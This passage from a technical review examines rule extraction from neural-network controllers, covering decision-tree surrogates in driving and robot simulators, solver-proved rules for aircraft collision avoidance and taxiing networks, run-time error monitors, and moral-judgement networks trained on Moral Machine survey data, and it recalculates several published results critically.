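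The half-cheetah has only 17 inputs and six actions, but ORCAID's model for it has a size of 3,215, which is too large to read comfortably. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models as judges and did not test whether people could understand the rules. The language models chose ORCAID over ordinary trees on seven tasks and were evenly split on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

The team also used the rules to find weaknesses in the networks. Many of the simulated robots are symmetrical, so a response that works in one position should also work in its mirror image. The team took an extracted rule, reversed the sign of one or more inputs in its condition, and let the mirrored rule override the network wherever it applied. If the reward rose significantly, the network had not fully learned the symmetry. On the lunar lander, this test found an improvement in between 67% and 100% of runs,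 depending on the settings, and the largest improvement was 8.2%. With rules from ordinary trees, the test found an improvement in every run, but none exceeded 4.9%.

An engineer could use a similar test to check whether a driving network swerves well around obstacles on the left but badly around those on the right. But roads are less symmetrical than swimming robots because traffic keeps to one side, so some differences between left and right would be correct.

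### Pruning trees and learning from images

Another way to get a readable policy is to extract a large decision tree and prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 end points from ten trained networks. Most trees performed about as well as their networks, but the half-cheetah tree earned only 56% of its network's reward, and the tree for a two-legged walker earned 46%. On one version of the lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted. If so, the tree controls the lander better but is a poor description of the network's faults.

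Their pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes in batches, and runs the policy again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing smaller parts of it. On the continuous version of the lunar lander, this cut the tree from 1,024 end points to 32, while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The decline was uneven, since an intermediate tree with 121 end points averaged only 136.8. Results also varied widely between landings, with a standard deviation of 91 or more at every size listed.

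Pruning branches by visit count is risky in a car, because the least-visited branches include those for emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward. But this check protects only branches that affect the reward in the test runs. If no pedestrian steps out in those runs, the method can delete the branch for pedestrians without reducing the reward.

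These tasks all supply meaningful inputs, such as speeds and angles. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, instead used two Atari games that the networks play from images. Their method extends SILVER, a 2025 framework for simple tasks with two possible actions. A separate neural network compresses the images into 16 numbers. The method then calculates each number's Shapley value, which measures its average contribution to the chosen action, and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks a state about equally far from both centres and labels it with the game-playing network's action there. It then fits a tree or a formula, the surrogate, to the labelled states. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so its surrogate learns from only 36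 labelled states.

One path through a Ms. Pac-Man tree gives this rule: if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, take action 7. The rule is easy to follow, but a reader cannot tell whether it concerns a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit because, as Qian and Zhao acknowledge, the features have no explicit meaning.

Surrogates with higher fidelity also did not always perform better in these games. One formula agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man network in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for Road Runner agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but slightly outscored it. High fidelity therefore does not show that a surrogate can safely replace its network.

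### Racing cars and simulated traffic

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues extracted short programs from networks that drove in TORCS, a racing simulator. The input was 29 clean sensor readings, including the car's position on the track and its engine speed, and the output was acceleration and steering. One acceleration program set a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car was almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise, and used a standard control formula to reach it.

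The search for programs used a form of retraining on visited states. When the researchers switched off this retraining, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could complete a lap of either track. With retraining, the program lapped the easier track in 61.6 seconds, compared with 54.3 for the network, and the harder one in 159 seconds, compared with 110.

The programs also drove more smoothly and handled new conditions better. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the network always crashed and the program always finished. This is a good reason to let the program drive, but because the program didn't crash on those tracks, it cannot explain why the network did.

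*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports how often networks and surrogates crashed on five TORCS tracks. The researchers repeated training 25 times per track and calculated the share of runs that ended in a crash. They compared VIPER-style trees with trees from their own method, PROPEL, which repeatedly uses a neural network to improve a tree and then extracts a new tree from the combination.

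| Track | Network | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 24% | 24% | 4% |
| E-Road | 28% | 28% | 4% |
| Aalborg | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Ruudskogen | 68% | 68% | 24% |
| Alpine-2 | 92% | 92% | 36% |

The VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as their networks, which suggests that they reproduce the networks' faults. That would be a strength for Goodall's engineer. However, equal crash rates do not show that a tree and its network left the track at the same bend or for the same reason. PROPEL's trees crashed much less often, but they are new controllers and do not describe the original networks. The hand-written controller that PROPEL started from never crashed, although on G-Track it took about four times as long per lap as the network.

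Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, ran tests on four simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car had to stay in a curving lane, using 12 inputs such as its heading and sideways speed. In the other three, a car had to keep traffic flowing smoothly around a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure of eight, using the exact positions and speeds of all the vehicles. The table gives the average reward, with the number of end points in each tree.

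| Task | Network | Tree without retraining | Tree with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 478.2 | −359.0 (256) | 395.2 (16) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.7 | 123.2 (32) | 121.5 (16) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,011.9 | 503.2 (256) | 1,249.4 (31) |
| Figure of eight | 1,104.3 | 831.1 (256) | 1,113.8 (16) |

Retraining made the trees smaller and better on three of the four tasks. On lane keeping, it turned a tree that failed badly into one that earned 83% of the network's reward with a sixteenth of the end points. Its sixteen rules are few enough to read. But we cannot tell from the rewards how often the cars collided, or whether the trees collided in the same situations as the networks.

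Paleja and colleagues train a tree directly by reinforcement learning, with a short linear formula at each end point, instead of extracting rules from a network. On lane keeping, a tree with 16 end points and two inputs per formula scored 458.5. They also show that a seemingly small simplification can severely reduce performance. An older design, the "soft" tree, blends its branches and tests weighted sums of all the inputs. One such tree scored 464.7 on lane keeping, but −43,526 after it was converted to an ordinary tree that tests only the most heavily weighted input at each node.

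### How far the simulators are from a road vehicle

Recent studies with more realistic driving tasks use rules in other ways. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used highway-env, a simple simulator in which a car changes lanes, accelerates and brakes among other vehicles. A separate program, called a shield, blocks any action that would violate the 20-metre safe distance, and decision trees explain the shield's decisions. An investigator could use the trees to see why the shield blocked a lane change, but not why the driving network chose it.

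In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a model to drive from camera images in CARLA, a detailed city simulator. The training encouraged the network to respond to small, separate parts of the image. The model completed more of its routes and committed fewer infractions than the leading competing models. An engineer can see which parts of the image the network responded to, but the method doesn't produce an if-then rule to test on other images.

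*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a driving model to follow rules instead of extracting rules from it. The researchers rewarded the model for obeying rules from the UK Highway Code. When they left out the rule on giving way, violations of it rose from 0.0% to 6.1%, while compliance with the rules on speed and following distance hardly changed. The model had not learned the missing rule from the others. A violation rate of 0.0% also covers only the tested situations, and the model may follow other rules that nobody wrote down, including the kind of hidden preference that worried Goodall.

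The extraction studies avoid the hardest part of real driving because the simulator supplies exact values for the important inputs. A real car's software has to infer values such as a pedestrian's position from sensor data and may get them wrong. Even with exact inputs, the extracted trees can be large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used 50 inputs and produced trees with about 1,800 or 4,200 end points per agent, depending on the permitted depth. A camera image has far more inputs, and the SILVER results show that compressing them first can leave rules that nobody can interpret.

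*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests a driving system in which a neural network would handle perception and an extracted tree would act as a safety layer for path planning, so that auditors could check why the car braked or swerved. The tree extracted in the paper matched its network's 100% success rate on a simulated control task, but the driving system is only a suggestion. It would also need driving software with a separate planning stage that takes meaningful inputs, which an end-to-end model may lack.

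The crash figures are also of limited use because TORCS networks that crash after between 24% and 92% of training runs are far less reliable than anything a manufacturer could put on a public road. A surrogate can learn to reproduce such common failures from a modest number of examples. A production network fails much more rarely, so the researcher would first have to find enough failures to train the surrogate.

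Retraining becomes harder with raw sensor data. When a surrogate drifts towards the kerb, the program has to query the network for its response to the camera images from that position. Recordings of real traffic do not contain those images, and letting a faulty surrogate steer a real car to collect them would be dangerous. A simulator therefore has to generate them, and the network may react differently to artificial images than to real ones. An inspector who wanted to extract rules this way would need access to the manufacturer's network, a simulator that reproduces the car's sensors, and evidence that the network behaves the same in simulation as on the road.

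## Engineering trials with rules checked by a solver

The surrogates in the simulation tests had to imitate a whole policy, and researchers could only measure how well they did it. Prophecy, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, has a narrower aim. It extracts separate rules about one chosen property of a network's output, such as "the digit is a 5", and then asks a solver to prove them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version, which works as follows:

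1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the neurons of one layer, usually near the output. The record can contain their exact values or only whether each neuron is on or off.
2. Note for each input whether the output has the chosen property.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts the property from the neurons. Keep only the pure branches, meaning those whose recorded inputs all agree, and turn each into a rule.
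4. Test the rules on fresh data.
5. Take the rule that covers the most recorded inputs and have the solver, Marabou, search for a counterexample. If it finds one or runs out of time, shrink the region and try again.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In its first layer, neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and neuron B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For the recorded inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1), A is on, B is off, and the network chooses class 1. With both neurons on, it chooses class 1 for (1, 0) but not for (4, 3), so the method drops that branch as impure. The remaining rule is "if A is on and B is off, the output is class 1". It holds for every input because, under that condition, the later layers give class 1 a score of 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and the other class the negative of that,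 and x₁ − x₂ is positive whenever A is on. Here the rule also translates into an oblique rule about the inputs, "if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the output is class 1". In a deeper layer, one neuron rule can correspond to a great many such input rules.

### What a proof covers

In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The rule for "5" has 12 conditions on the last ten neurons and covers 4,332 training images. Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The rule for "2" uses the preceding layer and covers 917 training images. In a 20-minute run, Marabou proved that the network does not classify any input in the rule's region as a digit from 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. A complete proof may not exist, since about 5% of the new images that met the rule's conditions were not correctly recognised 2s.

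The rule for "5" was probably easy to prove because its layer has one neuron per digit and seems to contain the network's final scores. If so, the rule mainly requires the score for 5 to be high and the other scores to be low, which explains very little. According to the 2019 paper, rules from a layer too close to the output are uninteresting.

A completed proof also covers less than the rule's wording suggests. Marabou checks only inputs whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges found in the training images that the rule covers. If the first attempt fails, the tool fixes the layer's neurons at the values they had for a single training image. Those values alone determine the output, so a proof obtained this way shows little more than running the network on that image would. Anyone who relies on a "proved" rule therefore needs to know which inputs and neuron values the proof covered.

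Marabou cannot prove that an answer is correct either, because that would require a formula for what a 5 looks like. The same problem arose with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section. The researchers wanted a rule for when its error is below 0.192, but they knew the true noise level only for the measured cases. They therefore used the solver to check instead whether the prediction stays within a certain range.

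### Aircraft collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version uses 45 neural networks. The inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance and direction to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The output is one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Of the trials, this one is most like Goodall's case of a network that chooses among a few crash manoeuvres.

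In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, to study one of the 45 networks. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. One rule for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs. Reluplex took five minutes to prove a stricter version, which has conditions on 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer.

The researchers also proved 3,600 rules about the inputs themselves, at about a minute each. These rules came from only 5,532 recorded inputs, about 1.5 per rule, and cover about 5% of the inputs that the single neuron rule covers. Nobody could get an overview of the network by reading so many rules.

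Some individual results were much easier to read. For one combination of distance, direction and heading, the analysis indicated that neither aircraft's speed affected the "clear of conflict" advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them. The researchers also turned rules into upper and lower limits on each input, which experts could check. However, some of these limits came from rules that the solver had failed to prove within 12 hours, so an expert's approval of a limit does not mean that the underlying rule has been proved.

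Neuron rules can also speed up proofs of requirements that engineers have written in advance. To prove that situation A always leads to advice B, the solver can first prove that A always produces a certain neuron pattern, and then that the pattern always leads to B. For one requirement, the two steps took 7 minutes instead of 31. The solver had run for 12 hours on another requirement without proving it. The researchers then used neuron patterns to divide that proof into two groups of smaller checks. The first group finished in an hour, and the slowest check in the second took 2 hours 10 minutes. The checks ran in parallel, so these times overstate the saving in total computation.

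### Airport taxiing

Proofs were harder to obtain for networks that use camera images. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, uses a picture to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and the angle of its heading. *Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, extracted rules that predict whether these estimates are right. According to one rule, which covered 1,792 images, the estimated distance is within one metre of the true one if five particular neurons are off. Marabou could not handle this type of network, so the team tested the rules on 2,777 new images instead of proving them. Precision, the share of covered images for which a rule is right, was very good for the rules that predict correct estimates and above 70% for those that predict errors.

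For proofs, the team used TinyNet, a much smaller network for the same task that reduces each picture to 128 brightness values. They examined 111 sequences of consecutive images that shared a neuron pattern, and proved for 33 of them that the estimated distance from the centre line stays within 10 metres. This guarantee is modest because it limits the network's estimate, not the aircraft's actual position. A network that always output zero metres would pass the same check even if the aircraft had rolled onto the grass.

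The failed proofs may have been more useful to engineers. In a second set of images, the solver found counterexamples for 19 of 58 sequences. These were artificial images similar to the real ones, but with estimates above 10 metres. Kadron and colleagues suggest starting with small networks that a solver can handle and adding complexity only as needed.

### From neurons to concepts

A crash investigator can't interpret a condition like "if neurons 53, 33, 71, 64 and 67 are off". Feature-guided analysis is an attempt to link such conditions to concepts. People label a set of images according to whether each contains, say, a pedestrian, and the program builds a decision tree that predicts the label from the neurons' activations. The resulting rules have the form "if these neurons meet these conditions, a pedestrian is present".

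The original trials used 450 taxiway images with TaxiNet and 4,000 street images with YOLOv4-Tiny, a network that detects objects for automated driving. The table gives some of the results on fresh images, as reprinted in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025). Recall is the share of images with the stated feature that the rule covers.

| Rule's conclusion | Conditions | Precision | Recall |
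|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing: centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| Taxiing: no skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Driving: vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| Driving: pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| Driving: pedestrian absent | 14 | 77% | 22% |

The method keeps only pure branches, so all of these rules were right for every training image they covered. When there are few labelled images, this can be weak evidence that a rule is sound, as the rule about skid marks shows.

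The pedestrian rule is too weak to translate neurons into words. Even if a solver proved that a car always brakes when the rule's 25 conditions hold, the proof would not apply to 65% of the images that contain a pedestrian. In addition, 30% of the images that meet the conditions contain no pedestrian.

Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original trials because the TaxiNet data belong to Boeing and nobody had released the retrained driving network. They rewrote the program and tested it on handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma, a blood cancer. Average precision was above 99% on both, with a recall of 60% for digits and 46% for lymphoma. These tasks were easier, however, because most of the "concepts" were the classes that the networks had learned to recognise. The lymphoma labels came from a network's predictions, and the team kept only images on which it was more than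 95% confident. High precision on lymphoma therefore means that the rules agree with a network's high-confidence predictions.

In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) raised recall by joining up to ten rules with "or". Different branches of a tree never cover the same image, so their recalls add up. In an example from the paper, one rule covers 2,900 of the 4,000 images that have a feature and wrongly covers 31 others, while a second covers the remaining 1,100 and wrongly covers 221. Together, they have a recall of 100% and a precision of 4,000/4,252, or 94%. In the tests, recall rose by about 26 percentage points on digits and 31 on lymphoma, and precision fell by less than one point. However, joined rules are longer. The single rules for digits in the 2025 study averaged 23 conditions, so joining ten of that length would give about 230.

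### Rules as run-time monitors

A rule used to raise an alarm can be useful even if people can't read it. A run-time monitor runs alongside a network in operation and flags outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early test on traffic signs, in which the monitor gave a warning when it detected an unfamiliar pattern of neuron activity. It gave warnings for 4.58% of the images, and the network had misread the sign in 54.54% of those cases. The researchers also tried the technique on a network that identifies the car ahead on a motorway.

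*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test Prophecy as a monitor. Prophecy learned rules for the network's right and wrong answers at several layers and combined the layers' results by vote. The main image test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a network that classified about 80% of them correctly. SelfChecker, a competing monitor, compares the activity in each layer with the activity that the training images produced, rather than using if-then rules.

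| Monitor | Wrong answers detected | Right answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% |
| SelfChecker | 64.0% | 3.0% |

Prophecy did badly at first because the network had made few mistakes on its training images, so the tree had few errors to learn from. Training the tree on a balanced mix of right and wrong answers helped a great deal, but nearly half of the resulting warnings were false. That share would be higher with a more accurate network. If a network erred on one image in 1,000 and the monitor still flagged the same proportions of right and wrong answers, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every real one. At ten images a second, a driver or a backup system would face nearly two false alarms every second.

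Pinconschi and colleagues rank a third monitor, DeepInfer, as the best on average, but its published figures are inconsistent. They imply that the network misclassified 4,401 of the 10,000 test photographs, when it misclassified 1,955. The totals match if the counts of true and false alarms were swapped. In that case, DeepInfer detected 76% of the errors but also flagged 49% of the correct answers, which would make it a poor monitor. The team warns that the results of such tools are hard to reproduce and compare.

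In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used rules that predict errors as a guard for TaxiNet. If an image meets one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another. Of 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. The network classified the aircraft's heading correctly, among three categories, for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. The published counts imply that the guard rejected 34% of the images with a wrong heading and 11% of those with a right one. Some of that 11% may have deserved rejection because the estimated position was wrong.

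The team then calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn too far, and found that the guard lowered both risks. The calculation assumed that every new picture has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of whether the previous one passed. The system gives up after ten rejections in a row, which under this assumption happens about once in 30 million attempts. The true risk of giving up is probably much higher, because real pictures taken moments apart look alike, so if the guard rejects one, it will probably reject the next. Kadron and colleagues had found up to 65 consecutive images that met the same error rule.

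### The test on CLIP

The largest network in these trials was CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues used the 2025 version of Prophecy to look for rules that predict when CLIP confuses cars with trucks. CLIP was right on 98.12% of 5,173 images, and they used all 97 of its mistakes and 400 correct classifications. For each image they recorded 263,168 activations from one layer. On new images, the best rule for correct classifications had a precision of 67%, and the best rule for incorrect ones had a precision of 36%. They say these rules show potential.

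A calculation from the published percentages suggests otherwise. They fit a test set of 100 correct and 49 incorrect classifications:

- The rule for correct classifications covered 103 images and was right about 69 of them (66.99%). Always answering "correct" would have been right for 100 of 149 images (67.1%).
- The rule for incorrect classifications covered 11 images and was right about 4 of them (36.4%). Picking 11 images at random would have found between 3 and 4 mistakes on average.

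The coverage figures in the paper's appendix also fit a total of 149 images. So neither rule was noticeably better than chance, although both had been right for every training image they covered. With 263,168 activations and only about 350 training images, a tree can easily find a few activations that separate right from wrong answers by coincidence. A second attempt, with separate rules for cars and trucks, again identified only 4 of the 49 mistakes. An end-to-end driving model could pose the same problem, since it has a huge number of activations and may have few recorded crashes.

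### What was in use

None of these trials put extracted rules into service. The ACAS Xu rules came from a neural-network version that the Federal Aviation Administration was still exploring. Boeing's taxiing network was a research prototype that its developers demonstrated in the X-Plane flight simulator, and Păsăreanu and colleagues had not yet tested their guard on hardware. The feature-guided trial on street images used an object detector that researchers had trained themselves, and it did not involve a manufacturer's software or any braking or steering decisions. Gopinath and colleagues list NASA, Boeing and the US Department of Transportation among the organisations that have explored Prophecy, but the applications they describe are research studies.

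## Moral judgement networks and crash decisions

Goodall's second phase would use a network that has learned from people how to choose between harmful outcomes. Researchers have since trained several networks on moral judgements, but the published experiments used only written cases, survey answers and simulated scenarios, and none put such a network in a road vehicle. Manufacturers do not publish all their software, so a production car could contain one without outsiders knowing.

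### What an extracted crash rule could reveal

To compare the paths open to a vehicle before a crash, Goodall suggested a simple formula for the expected harm of each path X:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X).

The sum covers the possible outcomes x. Here s(x) is the severity of an outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the vehicle takes path X. The vehicle takes the path with the lowest total.

Goodall's example is a bus that suddenly veers into an automated vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge (a severe crash), hit the bus head-on (a moderate one), or try to squeeze past, which ends in a severe crash unless the bus swings back in time. Suppose a severe crash has a severity of 10 and a moderate one 4, and the bus has a 10% chance of swinging back. The expected severity is 10 for driving off the bridge, 4 for hitting the bus and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for squeezing past,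 so the vehicle hits the bus. Squeezing past would be best only if the chance of the bus swinging back were above 60%. If the moderate crash were rated 8 instead, a chance above 20% would be enough. Goodall considered the severities the most morally difficult part of the formula, because they depend on questions such as whether the number of people on the bus matters.

A network that learns from examples never states its severities, but an extracted rule could reveal them. Take a hypothetical car that can either stay in its lane, which kills its occupant with probability p, or swerve, which kills a pedestrian with probability q. If the two deaths have severities s₁ and s₂, the expected harms are s₁p and s₂q. The car therefore swerves when

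q < wp, where w = s₁/s₂.

With w = 1, both lives count equally. If the manufacturer's network has learned w = 2, a reader can see immediately from the oblique rule "if q is less than 2p, the network swerves" that the occupant's life counts double.

Axis-parallel rules turn this boundary into steps. One rule might be "if p is over 0.1 and q is under 0.2, the network swerves". Three more use the pairs 0.2 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.4 and 0.8, and a fifth predicts a swerve whenever p is over 0.5. If all combinations of p and q were equally common, these five rules would match the network 95% of the time. But the weight is hard to read from the rules. The limit for q stays at 0.2 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so it is twice as high as p at the start of that range but about equal to p at the end, which looks like equal treatment. The rules also never predict a swerve when p is below 0.1, although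 the network often swerves there. If most real cases involve such low risks, fidelity on the road could be far below 95%.

An inspector who can set p and q directly can find the weight w without a rule set. With p fixed at 0.2, the inspector raises q until the network stops swerving. This happens at q = 0.4, so w = 0.4/0.2 = 2. An end-to-end driving model has no such inputs and would have to estimate the risks internally. The inspector then could not tell a preference from a mistake by looking only at the model's choices, because a network that weights both lives equally but overestimates the occupant's risk by a factor of two makes the same choices as one with w = 2. The inspector could object in either case, but an engineer would need to know whether to correct the weight or the estimate.

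### Networks trained on moral cases

*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes one of the first moral networks, which Marcello Guarini trained on 22 short cases unrelated to driving. "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" counted as permissible, and "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" did not. The network classified 38 further cases relatively well, but it could not give a principle or reason for its answers. It could also learn a bias for or against women if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing the same things, a small-scale example of the hidden preference that worried Goodall.

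Guarini (2013) later trained a network with 24 hidden neurons on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network processes each case phrase by phrase, with phrases for who acts, whether that person kills or allows someone to die, the motive and the consequence. Guarini studied the neurons' values and queried the network by hand instead of running a rule extraction program.

The network classified all 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and all 37 cases of allowing a death for the same reason as permissible. Killing might count against an action and escaping a burden might count in its favour, or the two together might count against it as a single factor. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a blank phrase that the network had never seen, the classification changed to permissible. The network also classified killing with no stated motive or consequence as impermissible.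 Both results favour the first explanation.

The hidden neurons' values for a case of killing to escape a burden were closer to those for permissible cases, even though the network's final answer was "impermissible". According to Guarini, escaping the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden layer, and the output layer reverses the balance. Anyone who read rules from the hidden layer alone would therefore misidentify the decisive consideration.

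Guarini describes what the network learned as contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an action". In the form used here, a standard fixes the direction of an effect but not its strength. The standard on killing is similar to Wurm's monotonicity rules because it implies that adding a killing never makes the verdict more favourable. Wurm proved that such rules can never determine a network's output completely. Guarini's example shows why, since when one consideration counts against an action and another counts in its favour, the two standards do not determine which outweighs the other.

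### Models of the Moral Machine survey

The Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied far more data. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it should kill. The groups are drawn from twenty types of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some pedestrians cross against the signal. The site has collected about 40 million decisions.

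Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of these decisions from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person. They fitted a set of weights to each person's choices, then averaged the weights across people. In a dilemma, the car would add up the weights for each option and choose the option with the higher total. They proved that all the common voting rules would accept this option under their model, so the car would not need to simulate a vote among 1.3 million people in a split second. The system would act only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma and every legal rule that might settle it had failed.

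People in one country or culture may share values, and Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used this to learn from fewer answers. Their model reduces the characters to 18 features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", and assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average. If U is the weighted score for swerving minus the score for staying, the probability that the person chooses to swerve is

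P = 1/(1 + e^(−U)).

The team drew samples of up to 128 people from a set of 10,000 who had each given 13 answers. The model learned from eight of each person's answers and predicted the other five better than simpler versions that left out the group or the individual differences. People also took longer over dilemmas for which the model gave a probability near 50%, which suggests that the model captured some of what made a choice difficult.

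Neither model needs rule extraction, because "choose the option with the higher weighted score" is already an oblique rule with readable weights. The question is whether a neural network trained on the same survey learns anything that such a rule leaves out.

### From survey networks to readable models

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a method close to rule extraction, but to understand people rather than a network. They trained a network on 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians and fitted a readable model with 22 parameters to the same data. They then looked for the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most, worked out a principle to explain the difference, added it to the readable model, and repeated the process.

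They compared the model with the network because the raw answers contained errors. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma, which is much more plausible.

The table shows how often each model predicted a respondent's choice.

| Model | Accuracy |
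|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, with the added principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly the highest possible score, because people disagree with one another.

One principle the team added was to save humans before animals. The model then made mistakes about criminals, so the team had to add an exception. A new experiment confirmed the pattern. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. Respondents were also lenient towards children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. A fixed weight for each character cannot express this, because the effect of the adult depends on who else is there and on the signal.

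The final model is as accurate as the network, but by the bounds that applied to NeuroRule, its fidelity could be from 53.6% to 100%. It is probably near the top of that range, since Agrawal and colleagues built the model by removing its disagreements with the network.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer on Moral Machine data, and it predicted 77.1% of choices in new scenarios. They also queried it with pairs of characters to derive a weight for each type. Goel and colleagues used the total weight on each side to look for the neurons responsible, but "choose the side with the higher total" is in effect an oblique rule. Its fidelity was 92.1%, measured as agreement with the network's choices across 350,000 test cases, while always naming the more common side would have matched 77.7%. The remaining disagreements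 are perhaps due to combinations like the child and the adult.

Their analysis also shows the kind of preference an inspector would look for. With group size held constant, the presence of a pregnant woman raised a group's chance of being favoured by 12 percentage points. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. The network had learned from ordinary people's answers to count a homeless person's presence against a group, which few regulators would approve as a published rule.

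Simulated respondents would test rule extraction better than real ones, because the researcher knows the rule behind their choices. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) created thousands of simulated people who chose by weighted sums, and trained networks to predict their decisions. The networks outperformed a model like that of Kim and colleagues when the weights in the population were far from normally distributed. But nobody tried to recover the weights from the networks, which would have shown whether an extraction method finds the right rule.

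Researchers have also given Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 scenarios and measured how much each of nine factors, such as age or legality, changed a model's choices on average. These averages show how far a model's tendencies differ from people's but do not determine what it would choose in a particular crash, so they are closer to a heat map than to a rule set.

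### The nearest thing to Goodall's network

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) presented a network intended to take over from a car's normal software when braking cannot prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers describing the situation, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians on each path, and chooses to stay in lane, swerve left or swerve right. Two people with no training in ethics judged which of two actions was more ethical in crash scenarios. A second network learned their preferences and supplied most of the reward for training the first.

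The team wrote 200 scenarios and scored the network against a written rule to hit as few pedestrians as possible. The network followed this rule in only 42.5% of the 40 test scenarios. Always swerving left would have followed it in half of all 200. When the team removed the human feedback and trained the network on a written reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That figure cannot be a share of the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%, so it may not be strictly comparable with the 42.5%.

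Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the network learned this preference faithfully. However, the network never swerved left but did swerve right, and a preference for inaction should discourage both. Unless the self-sacrificing path was usually on the right, the raters' morals do not explain the difference. The team also reports that the learned reward fitted noise in the preferences, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning. With only two raters, nobody can tell how far the result reflects people in general.

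Counting the network's actions revealed the missing left swerves, but explaining them would require rules, which the team did not extract. Someone could try to extract them, since the network has 384 hidden neurons, not many more than the 300 in the ACAS Xu network about which Gopinath and colleagues proved rules. But the moral judgement network's 40 inputs would make proofs harder.

### Whether good judgement fits into rules

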